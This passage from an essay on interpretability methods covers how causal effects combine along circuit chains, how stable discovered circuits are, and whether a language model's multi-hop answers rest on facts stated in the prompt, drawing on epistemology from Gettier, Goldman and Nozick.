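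The difference matters for a claim about a chain. If a real backup takes over, the end-to-end effect of removing A understates what A did in the original run. If a component like R stops subtracting, the small effect is correct, because A was both helping and hindering the answer in the original run. We cannot tell which of these happened from the size of the effect alone.

### Averages do not compose

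Researchers usually report effects averaged over many prompts, and multiplying the average effects along a chain can give the wrong total even if multiplying the effects on each prompt gives the right one. Suppose that changing A raises B by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, and that each unit increase in B lowers C by 1 on the first half and raises it by 2 on the second. The average effects are +1 for A on B and +0.5 for B on C, and multiplying them gives a rise of 0.5 in C. But changing A actually lowers C by 3 on the first half and by 2 on the second, an average drop of 2.5.

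| Prompts | A's effect on B | B's effect on C, per unit | A's effect on C through B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | +3 | −1 | −3 |
| Second half | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| Average | +1 | +0.5 | −2.5 |

Both average links are positive, so the natural conclusion is that A raises C by about 0.5. In fact A lowers C on every prompt, by 2.5 on average. For two links with strengths *p* and *q*,

*average of pq = (average of p) × (average of q) + covariance of p and q*

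Here the covariance is −3, because B's effect on C is negative exactly where A's effect on B is positive. Averages can also show a chain that doesn't exist on any prompt. If A affects B only on some prompts and B affects C only on the others, both links appear in the averages, but a change in A never reaches C through B.

Social scientists know this problem from experiments on people. The political scientist Adam Glynn calls it the product fallacy. Kosuke Imai and colleagues warn that even two perfectly randomised experiments, one for each link, can give the wrong sign for the average effect through the intermediate variable. Researchers can rerun a language model but not a person, so they can measure the effect along the whole path for each prompt and then average.

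The more the links in a chain vary, the further the product of their averages can be from the true average. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. If two links in a chain both varied by that much, the true average would lie within 25 per cent of the product of the averages, so the product would have the right sign. But these are effects on the output, not on the next component, so they are only a rough guide. In the Mary and John circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the pure effect exceeded its mean for 22 of the 26 heads. If both links vary that much, the product can even have the wrong sign.

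### How much circuits vary

Redundancy and variation between prompts both make it harder to find the same circuit twice. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, classifies the connections that feed a component by whether the component needs all of them, needs any one of them, or adds them up. As in the toy network of three components, noising can miss connections that can replace each other, and denoising can miss connections that only work together. If either of two connections is enough, a search that aims for a small circuit will keep one and drop the other, and which one it keeps may change from run to run. The paper therefore recommends running both a noising search and a denoising search and comparing the results.

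Méloux and colleagues measured the variation by repeatedly searching for circuits in three small models, using edge attribution patching and similar methods. They defined the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.56 when they resampled prompts from the same dataset. It was about 0.8 when they generated new prompts or reworded the old ones, so the circuits are not arbitrary.

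Changing the search settings could change the resulting circuit much more. When one model compared years, two searches that differed in how they averaged scores and what they substituted for the original activations found circuits of 28 and 10 edges. The circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Their difference in size limited the possible overlap to 0.36, but three of the smaller circuit's ten edges is still very few. The two circuits matched the model's answers about equally well, disagreeing with it on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts.

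Some of the other comparisons are less worrying than they look. For the Mary and John task in the same model, the overlap fell to 0.071, but those circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. We would expect circuits that poor to differ from one another. Méloux and colleagues also count every edge equally, and they acknowledge that a core of important edges might stay the same while weaker ones change.

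They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above 0.8. A chain needs a stricter standard, because it breaks if any of its edges is missing. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72 per cent of their edges. If edges dropped out independently, a three-edge chain from one circuit would appear intact in the other only about 37 per cent of the time.

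## Tracing an answer to a fact in the prompt

A model can answer a question about its prompt correctly without using what the prompt says. It may have memorised the answer during training or guessed it from a name. Philosophers have long asked what connects a person's belief to the fact it is about, and two of their answers correspond closely to a causal chain and to end-to-end dependence.

### Being right by the wrong route

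In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier published two examples of people who have good reasons for a true belief but are right only by luck. In such examples, called Gettier cases, the person reaches a correct belief through the wrong connection. Most philosophers agree that these people lack knowledge.

Alvin Goldman proposed in 1967 that someone knows a fact only if an appropriate causal connection links the fact to the belief. In one of his examples, a man sees solidified lava in the countryside and concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. The mountain did erupt, but someone later removed all the lava. Then someone else, who knew nothing of the eruption, put lava there to make it look as if one had happened. The man's belief is true and reasonable, but the eruption did not cause it, so he does not know that the mountain erupted. If the original lava had stayed, a causal chain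 would have run from the eruption through the lava to his belief. Goldman also requires the man to be right about the important steps of that chain.

Robert Nozick's 1981 sensitivity condition requires that the person would not hold the belief if it were false. This condition concerns end-to-end dependence and places no requirement on the steps in between. The man with the lava fails this test too, because the hoaxer would have put lava there even if the mountain had never erupted.

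Sensitivity, like counterfactual dependence, can be lost from one step to the next. Suppose a visitor to a zoo sees a zebra and believes that it is one. Her belief is sensitive, because if the animal were not a zebra, it would probably be a giraffe or a lion, and she would notice. She can deduce that the animal is not a mule painted with stripes, but this second belief is not sensitive, because she would still hold it if the animal were a painted mule. Nozick accepted this result and rejected epistemic closure, the principle that people know whatever they correctly deduce from what they know.

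We can use these conditions without deciding whether language models have beliefs. Someone who claims that a model derived its answer from a fact in the prompt may mean that a suitable causal chain connects the fact to the answer, or that the answer would have been different if the fact had been different. These two claims need different evidence.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The usual test case is a question that requires two facts, but researchers studied single facts first. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising, to find where a model recalls a fact. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes later work on two facts. Models answered more two-step questions after researchers patched hidden states from later layers into earlier ones, which suggested that models normally look up the intermediate fact in the early layers. But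 another study from 2024 found that models could still answer some of these questions after researchers had removed their knowledge of the first fact.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known example. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt names the city, and the model has to supply the facts that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin.

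In the attribution graph, which describes a linear copy of the model, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. The word "capital" promotes a group of features that push the model to name a capital. This group and the Texas features both promote "Austin", partly through features specific to that word. The graph also contains direct positive connections from the Dallas features to "Austin" that bypass the Texas features. Both routes promote the same answer, so they reinforce each other, unlike the two routes in the cancelling network. At least one late feature instead lowers the score of "Austin" just before the model produces it. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features of this kind regulate the model's confidence.

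They then intervened on the original model, inhibiting groups of features by reversing their activations.

| Change | Result | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inhibit the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names another state's capital | The link from Dallas to Texas, and the effect of the Dallas features on the answer by any route |
| Inhibit the "say a capital" features | The model gives an answer that is not a capital | The link from these features to the answer |
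| Inhibit the Texas features and activate California features | "Sacramento" | The link from the state to the answer |
| Write "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" | The graph leads through California to "Sacramento" | The end-to-end effect of the city |

The researchers ran the Oakland prompt mainly to find the California features, but it also shows that the answer depends on the city. The swap from Texas to California is the most direct evidence for the intermediate step. "Dallas" was still in the prompt during the swap, so the direct connections presumably still favoured "Austin", but the California features outweighed them.

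None of these experiments changes the city while holding the Texas features at their original values, which would show how much of the city's effect bypasses those features. The swap can't measure this because the researchers pushed the Texas features below zero, which never happens when the model runs normally. They also needed stronger activations to redirect the answer when the inserted features represented places other than US states. The Texas step can therefore control the answer, but how much of the city's effect normally passes through it is unknown. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the output because constrained patching guarantees some of the effects between features.

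They conclude that the model performs genuine two-step reasoning alongside a shortcut, which seems right for this prompt. But this prompt is one of the successes they chose to present, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The same question in other models

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found both routes in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B when they asked it about Dallas. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automatic labelling method and tests it on 100 questions about capitals, half of which go through a US state and half through a country. The method found a group of features for the state or country in 97 of the 100 attribution graphs, and people who checked the other three found such features in two of them. The intermediate step was therefore present in 99 graphs, but its presence doesn't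 show how much the answer relied on it.

Interventions on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give partial support. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that 257 neurons mattered for the Dallas question. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched those found in Haiku. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the word "state". When they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model still named a capital, but of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron that responds to talk of state capitals could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

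These experiments test the later links better than the first one, from Dallas to Texas. The "Dallas" group contained two neurons, one that responds mainly to Houston and one that responds to various places in Texas. Suppressing them may therefore remove information about the state as well as the city. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping, has the same problem because one of its groups for the Dallas question is labelled "Dallas Texas". Steering that group lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7 per cent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 per cent. Steering groups with labels such as "western state capitals" left "Austin" above 94 per cent. The combined group clearly affects the answer, but steering it changes the city and the state together, so it cannot test the link between them.

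The largest set of swaps is in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026). For each of the 2,450 ordered pairs of the 50 US states, they tried to replace Gemma 2 2B's features for the first state's question with those for the second's. The model then named the second state's capital for 72.8 per cent of pairs. Swapping random features from the same layers worked for 0.7 per cent, and swapping features chosen only for their influence in the graph worked for 4.2 per cent. Unlike the graphs, these runs let attention respond to the change.

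However, each swap could involve the features for the city, the state, the capital or any combination of the three, and Birardi and Paulo counted a success if any of the seven versions worked. They also searched for a stronger setting when the default failed. Some successes may have come from inserting the new answer directly, so the 72.8 per cent is not an estimate of how often the state step controls the answer. The success rate also varied a lot by subject, and was 77.8 per cent for identifying who wrote the book in which a character appears but only 18.9 per cent for identifying a painter's first name.

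### Knowing both facts without combining them

A model can answer two single-step questions correctly and still fail the question that combines them. Liu and colleagues tested models on questions from a public dataset and also asked each step separately. Llama 3 8B answered both steps correctly for 1,029 of the two-step questions, but it answered only 609 (59 per cent) of those combined questions correctly. For four-step questions, the figure was 41 per cent. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a more extreme failure. Its questions, such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?", concern 100,000 individuals. For individuals in a held-out group, models could name the friend and give the friend's birthday, but in most settings they rarely answered the combined question correctly.

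In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in an eight-layer transformer that they trained from scratch on invented facts, each linking two entities by a relation. The training data included every single fact, but its two-step questions combined only facts from one subset, which I will call the practised facts.

The trained model could answer new two-step questions when the second fact was practised, even if the first was not. When the second fact was unpractised, its accuracy stayed near chance.

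The team then patched the intermediate entity, replacing the vector the model had for it by layer 5 with the vector for the same entity from an unrelated fact. Early in training, this swap usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later the model more often answered correctly despite the swap, as its accuracy on new two-step questions also rose. Replacing the vector with noise still damaged the answer, so the model was using the vector.

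The first step therefore worked, but the second failed. When the model answers a single-step question, it has already found the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output, so they never learn to look up an unpractised fact from an internal vector. Zhang and colleagues supported this explanation by training only the upper layers on the missing facts, with vectors as input instead of words. This substantially improved the answers to the questions the model had failed, although the extra training included no two-step questions.

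This resembles a chain with mismatched contrasts. A single-step question tests what the model answers when the intermediate entity is a word in the prompt, but in the two-step question the model must reach the same answer from a vector in layer 5. Answering the single-step questions correctly is therefore not evidence that the two links connect when the model answers the two-step question.

The form of the intermediate also seems to matter in larger models. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) compares methods for editing new facts into a model's weights, then tests the models on questions that combine an edited fact with an existing one. For three of the methods, the models answered 36 to 45 per cent of the questions when the intermediate's hidden state mostly resembled the model's usual state for the new entity, and 14 to 24 per cent when it did not. This is a correlation within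 each method, so harder questions could account for some of the difference.

The steps in longer chains may not run in order. Liu and colleagues inserted hidden states into a separate prompt and checked which entities the model then named. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, they could read the final answer from the hidden state of the last word at layer 4.2 on average, but could read the first intermediate entity from that of the subject only at layer 5.6. They did not see this reversal on two-step questions. The model may not use every entity that can be read this way, but these results make it risky to infer a sequence of steps from the logic of the question.

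### Facts that only the prompt supplies

In the Dallas question, both facts come from the model's training. Tracing an answer to a fact in the prompt requires a question that the model can't answer correctly without that fact. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) uses false statements, such as the claim that the BBC develops macOS. The test question is which country the company that developed macOS is from. The model should answer the United States if it ignores the false statement and the United Kingdom if it accepts it.

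The researchers screened their questions carefully:

- the model had to know the second fact without help;
- the false statement and the true one had to lead to different answers;
- the answer could not appear in the passage, which rules out copying it;
- the model could not already give that answer after reading the passage alone.

They needed the last condition because they were testing whether adding optimised text to the end of the passage would make the model accept the false statement. In one version, they optimised the text on the original question and on five or six two-step questions per passage. Success on those same questions would be weak evidence that the model had accepted the statement, because the added text might promote each answer separately.

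Even a well-screened question tests only end-to-end dependence. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) looks for the intermediate step by patching activations between puzzles that ask for different kinds of answer. A prompt might give several examples of a hidden rule, such as "EPFL, 41", which pairs a Swiss university with Switzerland's telephone code. Suppose a researcher moves one component's activation from this prompt into another that pairs cities with capitals. If the component carries the country, the second prompt's answer should move towards Bern. A component that carries only the university or the number 41 would not be expected to have this effect, so the test can distinguish the country from the university and the code.

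### A constructed example: born in Lyon

The following example is invented, and so are its numbers. A prompt says that Mara was born in Lyon and asks for the country of her birth, and the model answers "France". A researcher has found a component that seems to represent the country and wants to know whether the answer rests on the stated city. Three tests are needed:

1. Change "Lyon" to "Turin", let everything respond, and record both the answer and the country component's new value.
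2. Restore "Lyon", but give the country component the value it took in the first test.
3. Change "Lyon" to "Turin" while holding the country component at its original value.

The first test measures the end-to-end effect, and its record of the component also tests the link from the city to the country. The second tests the link from the country to the answer, using a matching contrast. The third measures the effect that bypasses the component. Turin is a suitable alternative to Lyon because it is in another country. Changing "Lyon" to "Marseille" should leave the answer at "France", but the same would happen in a model whose answer did not depend on the city.

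| What holds | Test 1: change the city | Test 2: change the component | Test 3: change the city, hold the component | What we may claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both links and end-to-end dependence | Italy | Italy | France | The answer rests on the stated city, through the country component |
| Both links, but a memorised answer or a correction restores the output | France | Italy | France | The country step can carry an effect, but the answer does not depend on the stated city |
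| Dependence through a shortcut | Italy | France | Italy | The answer rests on the stated city, but not through this component |
| Neither | France | France | France | These tests give no reason to think the answer rests on the stated city |

In the second row, the changed city triggers the restoration. For example, the model might associate Mara with France and fall back on that association when the prompt contains something incompatible. It does not do so in the second test, because the prompt still contains Lyon.

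In the last row, the model might say "France" only because it associates the name with that country. The answer would be right, and the prompt would contain a good reason for it, but the model would not have used that reason. This is the closest counterpart to a Gettier case. In the third row, the answer does depend on the fact in the prompt. A shortcut from "Lyon" to "France" may be a good way to answer, and only the claim about the intermediate step is wrong.

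A model that uses several routes can give the same answers as a model that uses only one, so the researcher should also record a score, the logit of "France" minus the logit of "Italy". In this example, the country component contributes 3 to the score when it represents France and −3 when it represents Italy. The table shows the score for three possible models.

| What else affects the score | Original | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
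|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shortcut that adds 1 for Lyon and −1 for Turin | 4 | −4 | −2 | 2 |
| A correction that adds 6 only when the prompt says Turin | 3 | 3 | −3 | 9 |
| A memorised answer that always adds 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

With the shortcut, the model gives the same answers as in the first row of the earlier table. But changing the city lowers the score by 8, with 6 of that going through the component and 2 through the shortcut. The Dallas experiments do not measure this split. With the correction, the score in the third test rises to 9, well above its original value. This rise reveals an opposing route that the answers alone would not reveal.

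The answer stays "France" in all three tests because the memorised answer outweighs the chain. But the score falls by 6 in the first two tests because the chain is working, so the unchanged answers don't prove that the links are missing. If the researcher instead set the component to −9, the score would fall to −4 and the answer would change to "Italy". The link would then look strong enough to change the answer, even though changing Lyon to Turin could not do so.

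A model is less likely to remember a birthplace for an invented person, though it may still associate the name with a country. With a real person, the researcher changes what the prompt says, not where the person was born. If the model remembers the true birthplace and gives it despite a false prompt, its answer is insensitive to the prompt's statement but may be sensitive to the fact. Nozick's condition concerns sensitivity to the fact, whereas the claim that the answer rests on the prompt concerns sensitivity to the statement.

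### When a backup stands behind a working chain

It may seem too strict to deny that the answer rests on the stated city merely because something else would have restored the answer. Nozick considered a similar objection to his own condition. A grandmother sees that her grandson is well when he visits. If he were ill, the family would tell her he was well to spare her feelings, and she would believe them. Yet she surely knows that he is well, because she can see him.

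Nozick solved this by holding the person's method fixed. If the grandson were ill and she still judged by looking at him, she would no longer believe that he was well. The same approach works for the model with the correction. If we change the city to Turin but keep the correction switched off, as it was in the original run, the score falls from 3 to −3 and the answer becomes "Italy", so the route that the model actually used is sensitive to the city. Goldman's condition leads to the same conclusion more directly, since the chain from the city to the answer was complete and the correction added nothing. On the view that causation is production, the stated city also helped to produce the answer.

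This is a good defence of the claim that the model derived this answer, on this run, from the stated city. But it requires evidence that the backup was inactive on that run, and components that look like backups often turn out to have been contributing all along. The memorised answer, for example, supplied 5 of the original score of 8, and holding it fixed leaves the answer at "France" even when the city changes. Nozick's rule for someone who uses several methods at once is roughly that the method that would prevail if the methods disagreed has to track the fact. Here the memorised answer would prevail, so by that rule the model's answer is not knowledge based on the prompt, even though a working chain connects the prompt to the answer.

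The reply also doesn't help anyone predict what the model will do with a different prompt. If a user discovers that Mara was born in Turin and corrects the prompt, the model will still answer "France", so the first test matters most to that user.
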